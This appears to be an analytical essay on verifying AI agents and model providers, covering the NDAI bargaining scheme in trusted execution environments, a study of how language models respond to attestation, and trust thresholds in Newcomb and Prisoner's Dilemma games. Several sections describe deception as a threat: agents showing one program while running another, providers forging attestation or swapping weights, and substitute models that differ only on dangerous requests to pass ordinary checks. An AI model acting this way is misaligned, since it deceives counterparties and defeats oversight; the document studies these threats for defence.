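*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that comes fairly close to joint construction with existing hardware. It addresses an old problem in economics. An inventor has to describe an invention to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use it without paying. In the proposal, the inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a shared TEE, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the TEE releases the invention and the payment together.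 Otherwise it deletes the conversation.

Suppose the invention is worth $100 with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could make $40 from it alone. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing, keeps the $40, and the buyer gets nothing. In the TEE, the agents split the extra $60 equally, so the inventor gets $70 and the buyer $30. In general, with α for the fraction of the value that the inventor could earn alone, the inventor's share is

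$$\theta = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

Stephenson and colleagues also explain why the inventor shouldn't just prove selected facts about the invention. A buyer looking for a forklift might receive valid proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds, pay for it and find that it is an elephant. An agent that accepts proofs of a few properties of another agent's code could make the same mistake, because if it doesn't know what the code is, it may not think to ask about an important property.

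The main theorem assumes agents that make no mistakes and a TEE that is secure enough. To allow for agents' mistakes, the buyer can cap its agent's budget. In one example, random errors in the price wipe out the buyer's expected gain at a certain size, and with a cap they have to be 50% larger to do so. To allow for insecure hardware, the parties can split the secret among several TEE providers so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If *p* is the chance of catching each colluding provider and *C* the penalty, the secret is safe up to a value of

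$$\Phi = k \cdot \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k} \cdot C.$$

With three colluders, a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of catching each, the arrangement protects a secret worth up to $21 million. If the chance is 5%, the limit falls to about $0.5 million. The lower figure may be more realistic if a provider can tamper with its own machines in private.

### How language models respond to attestation

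NDAI works only if the agents understand that they are in a protected place and act accordingly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. With confidential negotiation, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, though Bottazzi and Park had expected them to form more. They suspected that the models weren't taking the protection into account, and in March 2026 they reported a more direct test.

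Ten models played the inventor's agent. A buyer's agent asked for the technical details of an invention, and another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed). Each model did five runs for each of ten inventions in each of four situations, for a total of 2,000 runs. The agent was told in its instructions that it was outside a TEE in one situation and inside one in the other three. In two of those three, the agent also had to call a verification tool, which returned either a passing or a failing attestation.

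| Model | Told there is no TEE | Told there is a TEE | Passing attestation | Failing attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |

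An unsupported claim of safety raised average disclosure by 0.142, and a passing attestation added only 0.023 more. The effect of a passing attestation varied widely between models, with seven revealing more and three revealing less. After a failing attestation, all ten models revealed less than they did after the unsupported claim, and average disclosure fell well below the level for agents told that they had no protection.

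Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. But the attestations were simulated. No agent ran in a TEE, and the tool returned prepared text with entries such as "verified: true". The models had no signature to check, and whoever wrote the false claim in their instructions could also have written the tool's answer. A cheat would fake a pass but hardly ever a failure, so a sensible agent should react more strongly to a failure. This could justify the small average effect of a pass.

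It doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed about 71% less after a pass than after the bare claim. At least half of their replies after a pass scored zero. The order to check the environment may have made them suspicious, or they may have handled the tool call badly. A run where the tool returned something irrelevant would help separate these explanations. Bottazzi and Park also want to repeat the test in a real TEE, but a working NDAI system would hide the replies they need to score.

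## How reliable must the link be before anyone can act on it?

Evidence that the inspected weights are the ones running always leaves some doubt, so a person or AI agent who relies on it must decide how much doubt to accept. Let *q* be the probability that the link holds, meaning that the inspected code is the code that runs. How high *q* must be depends on the stakes and on what the running code does when the link fails. The calculations for Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are illustrations with invented numbers.

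### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced this puzzle to philosophers in 1969. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) gives the usual prizes: a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to leave the $1,000.

Suppose the player is an AI agent and the predictor has read its code. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, an agent that takes one box can expect *a* × $1,000,000. An agent that takes both can expect (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Evidential decision theory, which recommends the choice that would be the best evidence of a good result, therefore favours one box if

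$$a > \frac{1+r}{2},$$

where *r* is the smaller prize divided by the larger. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculates a threshold of 0.5005 for these prizes and calls it "not a very high standard of reliability".

An uncertain link lowers the predictor's accuracy, and how much depends on how the link fails. Suppose *a* is 0.9 when the predictor has read the right code, and *q* is 0.6.

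| What happens if the link fails | Overall accuracy | Result | Lowest *q* that reaches 0.5005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction is no better than a coin toss | *qa* + (1 − *q*)/2 | 0.74 | 0.13% |
| The running code does the opposite of the code that the predictor read | *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) | 0.58 | 50.06% |

Both results are well above the threshold. Even at 0.58, taking one box has an expected value of $580,000, against $421,000 for taking both. But the reliability required depends heavily on the kind of failure, as the last column shows. If a mix-up leaves the predictor guessing, almost any chance of a working link is enough, but if somebody has deliberately installed code that does the opposite, the link has to hold more than half the time.

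These figures assume that the agent doesn't know whether the link holds, perhaps because its provider supplied the code that the predictor read. But an agent that can swap its own code can show the predictor code that takes one box, then run code that takes both. It still has a 90% chance of the million and also collects the $1,000, so it expects $901,000 instead of $900,000. A predictor that foresees this has no reason to pay for code it can't tie to the running agent, so it needs a reliable link even when the agent doesn't.

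Causal decision theory, which judges a choice by its effects, recommends taking both boxes at any accuracy. Lewis takes this view because the player's choice can't change whether the million is there, and taking the $1,000 always adds $1,000. So *q* makes no difference to a causal agent already facing the boxes. But *q* does matter if the agent can choose its code before the predictor reads it, because that choice affects what goes into the opaque box. If the agent can't swap the code afterwards, the 0.5005 threshold applies to this earlier choice under causal decision theory too.

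Lewis also argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Each player gets $1 million if the other declines $1,000, and each player's choice is an imperfect guide to the other's. In that version, neither choice affects the other. When programs read each other's code, each program affects the other's choice, so a causal decision theorist also has to ask whether the code shown is the code that runs.

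### Showing one program and running another

Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A dishonest player shows the code of a conditional cooperator but runs a program that always defects. If the other player detects the swap with probability *d* and then defects too, the dishonest player can expect

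$$5(1-d) + 1 \cdot d = 5 - 4d.$$

Honesty would bring 3, so cheating no longer has an advantage once *d* reaches (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. In general, the threshold is the extra gain from cheating undetected, divided by what a cheat loses if detected. If a successful cheat brought 100 instead of 5, the threshold would be 97/99, or about 98%. A test that is good enough for small trades can therefore be nearly useless when a single betrayal would bring a large gain.

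An honest player that can't detect swaps gets 3 from cooperating when the link holds and 0 when it fails, while defecting openly brings 1, so cooperation is the better choice only if *q* is above 1/3. But *q* depends on what the other player gains by cheating. When *d* is below 1/2, every player who cares only about the payoffs will swap code, and *q* falls to zero. An honest player that estimates *q* from past behaviour could therefore be badly wrong after a small change in the quality of the checks.

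*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several programs that cooperate with copies of themselves. In response, a forum user predicted that mutual defection would easily return if players could fake their code with some probability. With the payoffs above, mutual defection returns once fakes succeed more than half the time, so the prediction is right if players can fake their code at will but too pessimistic if they can do so only occasionally.

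Simulations suggest that a slightly more reliable signal can be enough to turn mutual defection into full cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of eight programs a blurred signal about which program it faced. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. With a required confidence of 80% and signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium led to mutual defection when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When the required confidence was 50%, the switch came at 14%. Programs that required certainty reached full cooperation only when the signal identified the opponent exactly.

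In these simulations the opponent didn't control the blur, so the thresholds probably understate how much transparency players need against deliberate fakes. The single sharp threshold also depends on an assumption about an open question in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced cooperation, but there was no single clear threshold.

### False alarms and repeated games

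A check can also accuse an honest player. Block and Levine (2015), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, study players who each receive a noisy signal about whether the other follows the same code of conduct. They cooperate unless the signal reports a difference. Block and Levine use payoffs of 6 for a lone defector, 5 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. With *f* for the false alarm rate, cooperation is stable if

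$$d \ge \frac{1}{5} + \frac{4}{5}f.$$

The same method gives a threshold of (2 + *f* + *f*²)/4 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| False alarm rate | Detection needed, payoffs 6, 5, 1, 0 | Detection needed, payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 5% | 24% | 51.3% |
| 10% | 28% | 52.8% |
| 20% | 36% | 56% |
| 50% | 60% | 68.8% |

False alarms raise the threshold because they make honesty less rewarding. They also make honest players cooperate less often. At a false alarm rate of 10%, two honest players both cooperate only 81% of the time.

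Some outside tests meet these thresholds easily. Bruckner's one-word test had false-positive and false-negative rates of 7.3%, so it would catch about 93% of substitutes like those in its trials. But the equality test's power fell to near chance when a provider used an 8-bit copy for only a fifth of requests. A player should compare the threshold with the detection rate for the substitution a cheat would choose, not with the average in a published trial.

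Repetition makes weak checks more useful. Suppose the players receive one signal at the start, with no false alarms, and then play *T* rounds. With Block and Levine's payoffs, the best way to cheat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. That gains only 1, whereas a player whose different code is detected at the start loses the benefits of cooperation in every round. For two or more rounds, the threshold is

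$$d \ge \frac{1}{4T+2}.$$

It is 10% for two rounds and about 2.4% for ten. This works only if the rounds have similar stakes. An agent that behaves well in a hundred small trades to win trust for one enormous trade has much more to gain from defecting in the last one.

The check also has to come in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* considers inspections under formal agreements, where a violation is deterred if the inspected party expects to gain more by complying. It adds a critical time, the longest interval within which inspectors must detect a violation to meet the agreement's aims. Suppose a provider substitutes 1% of its answers and a verifier re-runs ten random answers a day. If re-running a substituted answer always exposes it, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching the provider within 30 days but only a 9.6% chance on the first day. If the provider needs only a day to benefit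 from the substitution, the verifier should use the lower figure.

### How large a secret can hardware protect?

The stakes also limit how far anyone should rely on a TEE. For the NDAI bargaining scheme, Stephenson and colleagues set a limit on the value of a secret that *k* TEE providers could steal only by colluding. They derive the limit by comparing what each provider would gain from colluding with what it would risk.

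Suppose the secret is worth *ω*. Each of the *k* colluders receives *ω*/*k* if they all escape detection and pays a penalty *C* if they don't. If investigators have an independent chance *p* of catching each colluder, the group escapes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Theft doesn't pay if

$$(1-p)^k \cdot \frac{\omega}{k} \;\le\; \left[1-(1-p)^k\right] C.$$

Multiplying both sides by *k* and dividing by (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> gives the limit:

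$$\omega \le \Phi = kC\,\frac{1-(1-p)^k}{(1-p)^k}.$$

The line just before this formula in the paper's main text doesn't match it. That line uses *p*<sup>*k*</sup> as the chance of detection, but this is the chance that investigators catch every colluder, and the formula needs the chance that they catch at least one. With three colluders, a 50% chance of catching each and a penalty of $1 million, using *p*<sup>*k*</sup> would give a limit of about $0.43 million instead of $21 million. It would also imply that requiring more colluders makes the secret less safe. The paper's appendix defines the probability correctly, so the final formula is the one to use.

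The table gives Φ as a multiple of the penalty.

| Chance of catching each colluder | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 6 | 21 | 155 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Requiring more colluders helps a lot when detection is likely, but far too little when it is rare. With a 0.5% chance of catching each colluder, even a group of five would profit from stealing a secret worth a seventh of the penalty.

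Stephenson and colleagues estimate a limit of about $1.03 billion for a scheme that needs three of five providers to collude. They assume that each has a 0.5% chance of being caught and would then lose its $7.5 billion share of the business. They value the whole business at $37.5 billion, based on a future market of $15 billion a year, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate.

The estimate depends heavily on how detection of one colluder relates to detection of the others. Stephenson and colleagues assume that a larger conspiracy attracts extra attention, so they raise (1 − *p*) to the power of *k*², here 9, instead of *k*. They don't consider the opposite possibility, that one hidden method works against every provider's machines and leaves the same evidence, or none, on all of them.

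| Assumption about detection | Chance of catching the group | Largest protected value |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion attracts extra attention | 4.4% | About $1.03 billion |
| Each detection is independent | 1.5% | About $340 million |
| Investigators catch all three or none | 0.5% | About $113 million |

The last assumption is plausible if all three providers use the same type of chip. If one attacker could break into all three machines alone, *k* would effectively be 1, and the limit would fall to about $38 million. The same reasoning applies to a provider that forges a report about its weights. The provider's gain from swapping the weights replaces the secret's value, and *p* may be very small if it can tamper with its own machine in private.

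Language models respond inconsistently to a passing attestation, although all ten that Bottazzi and Park tested shared less after a failing one. Their index compares the effect of a pass on a model's willingness to share secrets with the effect of a bare claim that it was in a TEE. A score of 1 means that only the attestation mattered, 0 that only the claim did, and a negative score that the attestation made the model share less. Grok 3 scored 0.97, GPT-5.2 about 0.1 and GPT-4o −0.81. Two agents could therefore act as if the same passing report implied very different values of *q*.

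### Combining uncertain links

To act on an inspection, a verifier needs all six claims in the chain from inspection to persistence to be true. If their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply. Six links that each hold with probability 95% give

$$q = 0.95^6 \approx 0.735.$$

That is enough for the agent in Newcomb's problem, but not for a decision with a serious downside. Suppose acting on the inspection gains 1 if the chain holds and loses 99 if it doesn't. Acting is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 99%, which requires each of the six links to hold with about 99.8% probability.

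Multiplying the links' probabilities gives the wrong answer when links fail for the same reason. A provider with a stolen signing key, for example, could fake the evidence for both loading and persistence. If six links that each hold with probability 95% fail only together, the chain also holds with probability 95%, not the 73.5% that multiplication gives. The true figure can also be lower than the product. A provider has to break only one link to cheat, and if it breaks exactly one each time, the failures never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 30% and the chain holds only 70% of the time.

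A verifier can avoid the error by estimating how likely each link is to hold given that the earlier ones do, then multiplying those probabilities. This method is always valid, but it requires the verifier to know what the links have in common.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on backup checks, where a cheat has to defeat all of them. Suppose a verifier demands reports from three makers' chips, and a provider has a 10% chance of forging each. If the chances are independent, its chance of forging all three is 0.1%. If half of each 10% comes from a single weakness that all three chips share, that chance rises to about 5%, or 50 times as high. This worry is realistic because DDRop worked against both Intel's and AMD's chips, and TEE.fail broke NVIDIA's attestation through the CPU.

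Repeated tests have the same problem, because a substitute that differs from the named model only on dangerous requests would pass any number of checks that use ordinary prompts. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes detecting a substituted model by replaying its recorded inputs. By the paper's reasoning, a substitute that passes one check with probability *p* has at most a *p*ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent checks. With a pass rate of 50% and 20 prompts, that chance is about one in a million. But a substitute that differs only on dangerous requests would have a pass rate of 100% on ordinary prompts, so adding more of them would not make it easier to detect.

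Suppose the verifier starts with *q* at 80% and thinks that 5% of possible substitutes are of this kind. If the genuine model always passes, then even after an unlimited number of ordinary prompts,

$$q = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 98.8\%.$$

This is just below the 99% that the high-stakes decision requires. More prompts of the same kind won't raise it enough, but a few prompts containing dangerous requests might.
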